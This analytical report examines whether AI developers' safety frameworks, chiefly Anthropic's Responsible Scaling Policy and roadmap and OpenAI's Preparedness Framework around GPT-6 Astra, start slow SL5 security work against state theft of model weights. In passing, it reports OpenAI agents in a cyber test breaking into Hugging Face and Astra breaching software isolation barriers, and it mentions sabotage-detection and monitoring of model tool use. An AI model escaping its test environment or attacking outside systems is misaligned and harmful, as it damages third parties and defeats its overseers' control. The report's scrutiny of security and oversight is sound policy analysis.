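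The draft standard would allow the company's own security chief to accredit the Red Zone. The example uses an outside inspector because a security chief facing a deadline has a reason to approve the room. A real plan would also need dates for buying the site and starting construction. Otherwise the public might not learn until month 24 that the building is a year late.

The last test can have a numerical standard. If a cap of 100 kilobytes a second on outgoing data works, testers who try everything for 24 hours should extract no more than 8.64 gigabytes, which is less than 1 percent of a one-terabyte file.

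If a model reaches the 1.4 trigger before September 2029, the company would have to either hold back the next model or invoke its escape clause and admit publicly that it is going ahead without SL5. The milestones show well in advance how many months short the company is likely to be, but they cannot prevent the shortfall.

### Signs that a commitment is failing

A developer cannot meet every target alone. SL5 may require clearances that only a government can grant, chips that only a supplier can design, and a method researchers have yet to invent for screening training data. A pledge that names no partner and sets no date for approaching one is a warning sign. A developer can still promise its own share of the work, such as applying for government sponsorship by June or signing a joint chip order by September.

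A deadline with no budget is also fairly easy to recognise. The company advertises no jobs in personnel security, applies for no building permits and assigns the milestone to someone who cannot sign contracts. In its updates, it says teams are "exploring" the subject. Outsiders can look for the job advertisements and permits, and the checker can ask the finance department how much the board has approved.

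A company can also meet its milestones by producing only documents. An inventory or a cost estimate is sensible in the first few months, but by the second year construction should have begun or someone should have lost access to a server. Anthropic met one of its first roadmap goals by writing an internal report on data retention, then decided not to set a further goal because other internal processes were already driving the work. That may have been reasonable for data retention. For SL5, readers should check whether each completed milestone has made anything harder for an attacker.

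As a deadline approaches, the cheapest way to meet it may be to narrow what it covers. The draft standard leaves each developer to designate which models need SL5, so a company could pass every milestone and then designate none. It could also drop sabotage from the threats it defends against. Or it could exclude certain kinds of insider, as Anthropic did for its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, arguing that the threats did not justify protection against them. A narrower scope can be right, but it deserves more suspicion if the company announces it without warning in the last few months before the deadline and it removes the most expensive part left to build.

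## What Anthropic's framework has produced

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and had issued nine versions by July 2026. The policy therefore provides the longest record of whether a written policy gets slow security work started. It has helped produce mostly software and access rules. The slow work has progressed as far as prototypes for an isolated research environment. Since October 2026, the public roadmap has had no separate goal for turning those prototypes into a secure facility.

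### What each version promised about state attackers

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that passed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the matching level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away. The strongest protection against states belonged to those later levels. Anthropic (2026) recalled in the post announcing version 3.0 that it had expected some of this protection to be difficult or impossible for one company. It had hoped that by the time models became that capable, the dangers would be obvious and governments would help.

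The early policy's one provision for looking ahead was a promise that Anthropic would define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. This required the company to think a level ahead but not to build anything. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped the promise in March 2025 because capability thresholds do not fall into neat levels.

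Version 2.0, in October 2024, clarified which attackers the ASL-3 security standard did and did not have to stop. It also stopped specifying individual controls and instead specified the result Anthropic had to achieve. Anthropic's policy page still includes a non-binding list of the controls it was planning at the time (Anthropic, 2026). Under these controls, staff would need a colleague's approval to access the weights, their computers would run only approved software, fake weights would serve as bait for intruders, and specialists would sweep the premises for listening devices. Many of the controls were already in place. None of the 17 entries involves a shielded building or a redesigned chip.

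In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic also addressed states as dangerous users, adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for automated research in two, one for models that could replace entry-level researchers and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

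Until February 2026, these details came under a general rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that if a state could cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, Anthropic had to stop until its security was good enough. A long stop would have been very expensive, so the rule gave the company a reason to start early on protections that take years to build, even though it set no date for them.

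Anthropic cites the ASL-3 protections of May 2025 as a case where its policy succeeded as a forcing function. It activated them for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. The protections combined filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons with security measures that, according to Anthropic, protected the weights from attackers other than states. Shortly before, in version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a widely shared trick for getting round the filters was more likely than such theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. The precedent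 is good evidence that a policy can speed up work on filters and access controls, but poor evidence about SL5, because top state attackers were outside its scope.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the general rule with a table. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another lists its recommendations for the whole industry. A security level that would hold off states appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, a developer make a strong argument that stolen weights will not make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4 security. Among its own plans, Anthropic says it will fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

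Neither column includes SL5, so even a developer that followed the recommendation would probably not stop a state that made stealing its weights a top priority. The recommended level of security would also drop if states joined a credible industry-wide safety regime, because developers would no longer have to treat those states as threats to model weights.

Anthropic has not changed the SL4 recommendation since, but it has changed the threshold that triggers it. Under version 3.4 (July 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a normal year, progress is ninefold, and doubling the rate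 makes it 81-fold (9 × 9).

The comparison is with the total rate of progress. Suppose chip supplies tighten and human researchers alone would manage only threefold progress a year, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, but total progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. A rival government would still badly want the model that did this. The test about replacing researchers might catch such a model, but a developer that waits until either test is met before starting its slow security work has very little warning time.

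### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

Anthropic often found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, though its original policy had assumed this would be clear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but evidence that left its own staff unsure was unlikely to persuade competitors or governments to do the same.

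The help Anthropic had hoped for in 2023 had not arrived. By its account, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and efforts on safety had made little progress at the federal level. The company also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone, and cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not currently possible. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

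The RAND citation is weaker support than it looks, because Anthropic's recommendation stops at SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. The company's argument about competition is stronger. If one developer pauses to improve security while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument is a reason not to promise a pause, but it does not apply to cheap early steps.

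Version 3.0 contains a conditional promise to pause. If Anthropic has a model that can automate research, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them. thezvi points out that this omits the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a close rival with weaker protections. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to wait for SL4 in that case. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has said explicitly that it remains free to pause in such cases, and in version 3.4 it says it would strongly consider doing so.

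Being late on security therefore has milder consequences for Anthropic than under the old policy, which would have required it to stop. Anthropic now has to describe the gap in its Risk Report, a public assessment of its models that it publishes every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

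### The roadmap, goal by goal

Version 3.0 of the framework introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap as its new forcing function. The roadmap began with eight dated goals. Anthropic archives the old wording, often with a note on how confident it was of success, and logs changes on the roadmap itself. As of November 24, 2026, the latest log entry was from October 19.

| Goal at launch | Target date | Result by November 24, 2026 |
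|---|---|---|
| Start "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two started by April 2; both closed as broadly achieved in October |
| Study data retention | April 1, 2026 | Report finished March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete on July 8 |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired on October 19 |
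| Beat outside testers at finding ways round the filters | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Harden security generally ("leveling up across the board") | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added in October |

The roadmap worked best for its testing goal. Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together, though it was only moderately confident that it would succeed. It then built an automated system and compared it with bounty programmes run between April and September 2026, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations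 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had said in advance what would count as success, and it finished almost three months early. However, the work required no construction or new hardware from a supplier.

A shortfall can disappear when a company retires the goal it missed, as Anthropic did with a different goal. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. It had promised to check a sample of its training data against this document and to test its safety arguments thoroughly, partly by examining models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. The data check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It did the other tests less extensively than it had intended. It reported both facts openly, but then retired the goal while it considers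 which alignment goals work best. It has not yet replaced the goal with an alignment goal that has a deadline.

Something similar happened with data retention, which matters for security because a company that keeps no record of how customers use a model has trouble detecting misuse. Anthropic had been highly confident it would finish the internal report, and it did. It then left the follow-up to other internal processes and said it had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models. That project may be more valuable than the report, but outsiders no longer have a deadline to judge it against.

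Two of the open goals directly concern theft. For "eyes on everything", Anthropic wants central records of all its critical development work, and AI systems that search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. This could help against insiders recruited by a state, a group Anthropic excluded from its ASL-3 standard in 2025. For the general hardening goal, Anthropic has a list of improvements and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by July 2027. It justifies the goal by saying that security depends on the weakest link, but it could meet the goal with several weak links left. The slowest items are also the easiest to leave until last. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to the goal because it is building more of its own. This addition is closer to the long-lead work than anything in the original eight headline goals.

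### The isolated research environment

The moonshot projects are the part of the roadmap aimed at the strongest attackers. When Anthropic set the goal in February 2026, it listed candidate projects and promised to start one to three of them by April. Each was supposed to resolve its main open questions within six months. The candidates included a small mock research environment under extreme security, a study of using confidential computing throughout model development, a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs, and a pilot in which even researchers could reach models only through a software interface.

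Anthropic chose the mock environment and a project called provable inference. It did not choose the vetting pilot or the confidential computing study, although vetted staff and secure chips are among the slowest items in the SL5 draft standard. Anthropic may be working on both elsewhere, but it has not published a date for either.

In the first phase of the mock environment, Anthropic was to list the components it needed and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines by May 15, then decide what to do next within two more weeks. Ten days before the May 15 deadline, Anthropic postponed this phase to September 30. The delay affected paperwork and analysis, the cheapest part of slow security work. If a 33-month building programme had followed directly from the inventory, the delay would have moved its completion from February to June 2029.

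Although Anthropic already doubted that isolated networks were feasible soon enough, it kept the first phase partly to test that view.

The log entry of October 19 is more encouraging about isolation. Anthropic had measured the loss of productivity in its prototype environments and studied the systems that would take longest to change before it could work on an air-gapped network. It had finished the inventory of controls and begun to put some into production. It planned to run trained models in isolated environments "in the near future". This plan doesn't necessarily contradict its doubts in May, because doing research behind an air gap is much harder than running trained models there.

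The original project was supposed to include matching physical security, but Anthropic reported that it had prioritised other work. Its prototypes can therefore show how much an isolated network slows researchers down, but provide little evidence about shielding, guards or accreditation. The omission is understandable at small scale, but buildings have one of the longest lead times.

Anthropic now probably has some of the best information on how long a leading developer would need to isolate its work. The October entry gives no durations, costs or productivity figures and does not name the slowest systems. Publishing a rough number of months for each type of work would help an attacker much less than revealing the exact weak points of Anthropic's network, and it would help other developers and governments plan.

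The other project addressed sabotage. An attacker who gets into a developer's systems might replace or alter a model to serve their own purposes. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all internal model output traffic. The signing has caught one rare, harmless error. Anthropic has renamed the technique inference verification because several methods could provide the same assurance. The project went from a plan in April to a prototype on production systems by the end of September.

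After these results, Anthropic removed the moonshot goal from the roadmap without replacing it. It described next steps for the isolated environment but set no dates for them. The study of long-lead systems would have been a natural starting point for a longer schedule with dates for a site, a chip contract and a vetting programme. General hardening had delayed the project in May, and by October the project no longer had a deadline.

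### How far ahead the roadmap looks

When the roadmap launched on February 24, 2026, its furthest deadline was July 1, 2027, a little over 16 months away. On October 19, after all the updates, that was still the furthest deadline, now about eight and a half months away. Anthropic had added goals in the meantime, but none with a later deadline. The two new policy goals are due in December 2026 and January 2027.

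A 33-month programme begun on the day of the launch would finish in November 2028. At launch, the roadmap covered about half of that period. By October, the time left on it was about a quarter of the length of such a programme. The public roadmap is therefore a plan for roughly the next year, and the period it still covers has shrunk. A multi-year roadmap would need later dates added as the early ones arrived.

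Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. It might reasonably answer that detailed goals for 2029 would be guesswork, since both the threats and the tools for defence might look quite different after such automation. But its own timetable schedules the general hardening for several months after the beginning of 2027, so even this work will be late if automation arrives that early. If automation arrives two years later, the slow protections that Anthropic has not scheduled could still be ready in time. Starting now makes the most difference in this second case, so a planner would want dates for it too.

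The unredacted roadmap may contain later dates. Anthropic says it removes material from the public copy to protect its intellectual property and to avoid informing attackers about its current defences. Either reason could justify removing a long-term building plan. Every full-time employee can read the unredacted version, though, which makes it a poor place for the most sensitive details of a future secure site, so such a plan might well be in neither version. Anthropic has not published a multi-year security roadmap, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has one.

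### The dispute over version 3.0

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He thinks *Time* was right to say the company had dropped its flagship safety pledge. In his view, the ASLs existed to force Anthropic either to take an expensive step or to admit publicly that it had not.

One of Mowshowitz's objections is that version 3.0 removed the mechanisms that kept Anthropic physically able to pause, and he worries that the company may no longer prepare for a pause. This matters particularly for lead times, because without the prospect of a pause, finishing a building late does the company much less harm. He also found that the first Risk Report offered little on automated research beyond efforts to increase security, and summed up the plan as largely "to wing it".

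He also infers from Anthropic's wording that it presumably does not expect to meet its own industry recommendation for automated research, a recommendation that includes SL4. Anthropic does not say this directly. It says it expects to meet its recommendation for ordinary chemical and biological weapons, but for automated research it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. Peter Wildeford, whom he cites, thinks that if Anthropic does not follow its recommendations even while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself will largely have failed.

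Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for it for about a year, defends it as a better way to pursue the same aims. In Mowshowitz's account, those aims were to push the company towards better safeguards, try out practices that others could copy, and build agreement about the risks. Karnofsky thinks some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. He also points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, though he accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise. He thinks people writing Risk Reports have less reason to slant the findings if the reports cannot block a release. Mowshowitz accepts that this makes the reports more likely to be honest.

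The roadmap's first eight months provide some evidence for both men's views. Anthropic graded itself in public, disclosed its doubts and said which parts of its goals it had not completed. Staff working under a rule that might halt the company would have had more reason to declare the mock environment complete. But the roadmap worked best as a forcing function on tasks that took less than a year. When general hardening competed with isolation in May, Anthropic could move the deadline without penalty, and when the first phase ended it did not have to set another. This does not show that the old rule would have done better. In more than two years under that rule, Anthropic never spelled out in any detail what ASL-4 security would require.

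The argument was still going on in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed decisions that he thought contradicted the company's stated caution, including dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He added that Anthropic's second, weaker framework, which supplements its policy, contains no binding rules on models used inside the company. That omission matters for SL5 because a model that automates research might never be released. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological requests aggressively and supporting export controls. These are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but none of them is long-lead security work.

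Calvin also counted Anthropic's in-house chip team against it, as a sign of acceleration. The team could help with SL5, because Anthropic would not have to persuade a supplier to add security features. Someone would still have to give the team the security requirements in time.

### The delayed training run of November 2026

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay of at least six weeks was meant to give the company time to improve the protection of its weights and the alignment of its models. Amodei said no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted it. HuffPost Greece adds in *Anthropic* that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic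 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it instead as a pause in general releases, which would affect customers sooner than a delay in training.

Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to security, alignment and related work. It reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods.

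The clusters go beyond the October plan, which mentioned isolation only for running trained models. They may be an early form of the weight enclaves in the SL5 draft, though "highly restricted" could mean anything from tighter permissions to an air gap. If Anthropic can now train its best models in such an environment, it has made faster progress than it expected in May.

This is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's side of the dispute. Anthropic held back a valuable model to improve the security of its weights, and Amodei presented this as the company's own choice. The delay did not obviously hurt the share price either. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that the newly listed shares were up 8 percent, though a share price can rise for many reasons. But no outsider could have demanded the delay, because the only dated security goal on the public roadmap was more than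 seven months away. Anthropic could have started training in November without missing any deadline. Six weeks is also short compared with the slow work, since a 33-month programme lasts about 24 times as long.

Amodei now wants a law that would require companies to assess their security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and let regulators block them if the risk is unacceptable. The law would restore much of the rule that Anthropic gave up in February and apply it to every developer.

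Another report from November could matter more if confirmed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times article, says Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy. This is weak evidence, but if that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's own recommendation of roughly SL4 would already apply, seven months before its general hardening is due.

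## What other developers' frameworks have produced

OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's, has mostly produced protections that a company can add quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework. OpenAI tightened its security, paused work that didn't meet the tighter requirements, and released the model 27 days later. None of the protections it described needed a new building or chip.

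### What the frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0), Meta (Frontier AI Framework), xAI (Risk Management Framework), Microsoft (Frontier Governance Framework) and Amazon (Frontier Model Safety Framework). METR lists the security of model weights as a common element, but this doesn't show which attackers each company plans for, since even a policy aimed at petty criminals would have a section on weights. METR lists an outdated version of Anthropic's policy (2.2), so other companies may also have newer versions than the ones it lists.

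In his IFP proposal, Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties. He was describing the framework's 2025 text, and a company can raise a required level by changing one line, so anyone repeating the criticism should first check the current version. The criticism also concerned only one capability. For SL5, the level of security a developer requires once AI can automate research is more important, because that is when the Task Force expects a top-tier state attack.

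Meta's framework may have no entry for automating AI research. *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. If that is still the framework's scope, a Meta model could come close to automating AI research without that ability triggering any protection.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dated April 15, 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber capabilities, and AI research. The table covers the two areas that matter most here.

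| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in AI research | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI research is fully automated |
| Trigger in cyber | The model removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets |
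| Attackers covered | Outsiders and insiders of no stated strength | Outsiders and insiders of no stated strength, and models that act against their developer's intentions |
| Security required | A list of controls | Development stops until OpenAI has specified a standard |
| Calendar date | None | None |

For High models, OpenAI requires multifactor authentication, logged access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock, and regular outside audits. The introduction to the appendix that lists these measures calls its contents illustrative, which weakens the promise, but the security list begins with the words "We will require". Nevo therefore overstated the case in writing that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that made terrorist attacks more likely.

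He was right about benchmarks, because OpenAI doesn't name a level of attacker. An auditor could confirm that every control is in place without learning whether the controls would stop a crime syndicate, let alone a state. Most of the list is ordinary good practice for a large technology company. OpenAI mentions data centre security and hardware from reputable suppliers, but not shielded rooms, redesigned accelerators or government-style vetting.

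OpenAI's requirements for Critical capabilities are stricter but unfinished. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of version 2, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to these capabilities. In principle, the requirement to halt development gives the company a strong reason to write its standards early. But OpenAI can write a standard in weeks, and it is free to choose one that it can also meet in weeks.

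OpenAI recognises the problem of lead time in its entry on AI research. Under the framework, by the time a model reaches the High threshold, the company must already have made "significant progress" on the large security investments that the Critical threshold will require. OpenAI also promises to begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. Neither provision specifies a budget, a building or a deadline.

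The gap between High and Critical can be short. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cyber in February 2026 and classified Astra as Critical on September 1, about seven months later. If AI research followed the same pattern, a developer that began 33 months of SL5 work when a model reached High would finish about 26 months after a model reached Critical. One interval from a different field is weak evidence, but the interval would have to be nearly five times as long for work begun at High to finish in time.

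Astra apparently had not reached High in AI research. OpenAI gave it 41 real bugs from internal experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78 percent, which OpenAI counts as below the High threshold. The trigger most relevant to SL5 therefore had not been met by September, even though OpenAI announced that month that it had reached its goal of an AI research intern.

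In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, including those on security. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires.

### The security case for GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately paused any run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

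On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from new tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter security requirements and a pause on Astra work that did not yet meet them. On August 18, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move into compliant environments, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

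The largest delayed training run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally found that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

The evidence for the finding was strong but not uniform. In OpenAI's tests, Astra needed 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and break out of its protections. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some security features, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company whose chief technology officer is Nevo, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, a result OpenAI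 could have used to argue for a lower rating but did not.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the August posts make it possible to sort most of the new protections by what prompted them.

| Protection | Timing | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of research workloads from the internet and from each other | Began after the July break-in | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
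| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Over by August 18 | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of tool use in training and tests, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required by August 18 | OpenAI cites both the incident and Astra |
| Monitoring of all other Astra work that uses tools | Added after the August 7 finding | The Critical threshold |
| Encryption of Astra's saved weights and tighter access to them | Announced August 7 | The Critical threshold |
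| Alignment tests that Astra models must pass before internal use | Described September 3 | The Critical threshold |

The incident came first and exposed specific weaknesses, so it probably explains most of the work on isolation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed it was not simply reacting to the break-in. That account is plausible for encryption, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in appearing to have acted on principle. Encrypting stored weights helps against thieves, but it would not have stopped agents from getting out of a test environment, which was the problem in July. OpenAI also announced the encryption within a day of its finding about Astra.

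The written threshold therefore prompted some weight security work, or at least sped it up. It is impossible to say how much would have happened anyway, because the two events were only weeks apart and the same teams were dealing with both. A company may also apply its own rules more strictly soon after an embarrassing break-in.

Whether OpenAI fully complied with its framework is debatable. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable standards. OpenAI kept developing Astra under the new controls and paused only the work that did not meet them. This complies if the new controls count as the missing standard, but in that case OpenAI was writing the standard after the model that needed it existed. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18 it still described that update as future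 work.

#### Weeks of work, at a real cost

OpenAI reports that the new protections were very expensive and delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is evidence that a framework can change what a developer does.

But all the listed measures use software, existing hardware or changes in working practice. The work on access controls and monitoring built on earlier efforts, which helps explain the speed. OpenAI does not mention in these documents whether it also started on a shielded building or a new chip that summer.

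Encrypting stored model weights is a quick measure that forces a thief who copies the file to get the key too. But the accelerator has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so storage encryption doesn't protect them while they are in use. The SL5 draft therefore calls for new security features in the chip.

Astra's abilities also make software barriers less dependable. OpenAI built a test with 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software that separate its internal systems, such as programs that control outgoing traffic. Astra broke through ten of them, compared with one for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its real systems have further layers behind this software, but a thief who stole Astra could also use it to attack other developers' barriers. This strengthens the case for limits built into hardware, which are among the slowest protections to add.

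OpenAI's safeguards for Astra were mainly meant to prevent misuse by users and unauthorised actions by the model. The system card also describes defences against weight theft, including limits on outgoing traffic, tools to detect theft attempts, and an insider-risk programme. It doesn't state which attackers these would stop or what RAND security level they reach.

OpenAI's leadership judged all of this sufficient for its highest cyber threshold, "Critical". That threshold therefore does not require SL5, which would have forced the company to delay Astra for years. When a developer meets the top requirement in its own framework, readers still need to find out what kind of attacker that requirement was meant to stop.

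The same system card shows that OpenAI can prepare for a threshold in advance. No model had reached Critical in biology, but the company was already developing four detailed threat scenarios for that level and had held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts on how to measure the danger and which safeguards to consider. A similar workshop on automated AI research could include a builder, a chip designer and someone who runs security clearances, and it would cost very little compared with the buildings.

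### Developers' staff on the SL5 Task Force

Some of the people who would have to build SL5 have already helped define it. The Task Force had about 40 members in May 2025, when Thiergart described it as a quiet effort, and it more than doubled within a year. Security engineers from leading developers worked in five groups, covering machines, networks, software, suppliers and personnel. They helped write the draft controls and looked for ways the controls might fail. Senior staff on a separate executive track advised on direction and pointed out obstacles.

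That contribution matters because government methods do not fit AI companies well. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that security clearances take too long for the industry and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens and could not be replaced. Strict division of information would reduce productivity too much, and leading engineers would refuse to move to a remote desert site. The draft addresses some of these constraints by allowing protected workplaces in cities and proposing private vetting. Without the developers' input, the standard might have been stricter but impossible to adopt.

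The acknowledgements in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues list four people at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. They also list former security leaders from Google and Google DeepMind, but nobody identified as a current employee of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. Those companies may still have contributed, because the list was unfinished and included only people who wanted to be named.

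It also does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI has agreed to build anything. The acknowledgements credit individuals, who do not necessarily endorse the contents. A security chief may join such a group to learn from others, to argue against an unworkable rule, or to prepare for a standard a government might later impose.

A company's commitment has to come from whoever controls its money. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decisions and provides the resources. An internal safety group advises, but leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. A signed chip specification or an approved construction budget would commit them, but Stuckey's name in the draft does not.

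OpenAI's framework could not have cited the SL5 draft, which appeared eleven months later. The revision that OpenAI promised in August will be a better test. OpenAI already aligns its security with NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft extends, so it could adopt some of the new controls without switching to a different system. If the revised framework still names no attacker and no protections with long lead times, OpenAI will have omitted them even though its own security chief had helped to define them.

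### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards is a summary. The company used a fuller internal report to decide on the release, and that report contains details it considers unsuitable for publication, including information that could help attackers. Developers also have good reason to keep the specifications of their buildings private, and any cooperation with intelligence agencies might be classified.

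Other omissions are harder to justify on security grounds. A developer could say roughly how much it spends on physical security, or whether it has begun any project that will take more than two years, without helping a spy much. This information would mainly help critics and competitors. Outsiders seldom know whether a developer is withholding information for security or to keep it from critics and competitors.

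The lack of a public roadmap is therefore weak evidence that a company has no plan. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer has started serious work on SL5 buildings and chips. A developer doing this work might publish no roadmap 80 percent of the time, while a developer not doing it might publish none 95 percent of the time. After seeing no roadmap, the observer should put the chance that the work is under way at

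(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

so the estimate barely moves, from 30 to 27 percent. The figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both kinds of company usually keep quiet.

An observer can learn more from evidence that is harder to hide. A large building needs permits, contractors and power, and a vetting programme needs investigators. Suppose a careful search for such traces would miss a real programme only 30 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the estimated probability that a programme exists falls from 27 to about 10 percent. The search has to include landlords and cloud providers, because a developer that rents its data centres may leave few traces under its own name.

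A published goal shows what a company is willing to be judged on, but not that it has started the work needed to meet that goal. OpenAI promises regular outside audits of its security and periodic public summaries of the findings. An auditor could largely settle whether the work has started by reporting whether projects with long lead times exist and are on schedule, without describing them.

When a company says nothing publicly about reaching SL5, customers, employees and regulators have no date to hold it to, whatever it may be building in private. Its silence also makes it hard to test the argument that only a written commitment will start the work. The best counterexample would be a developer quietly building an SL5 site without having promised one, which is also the case outsiders are least likely to discover.
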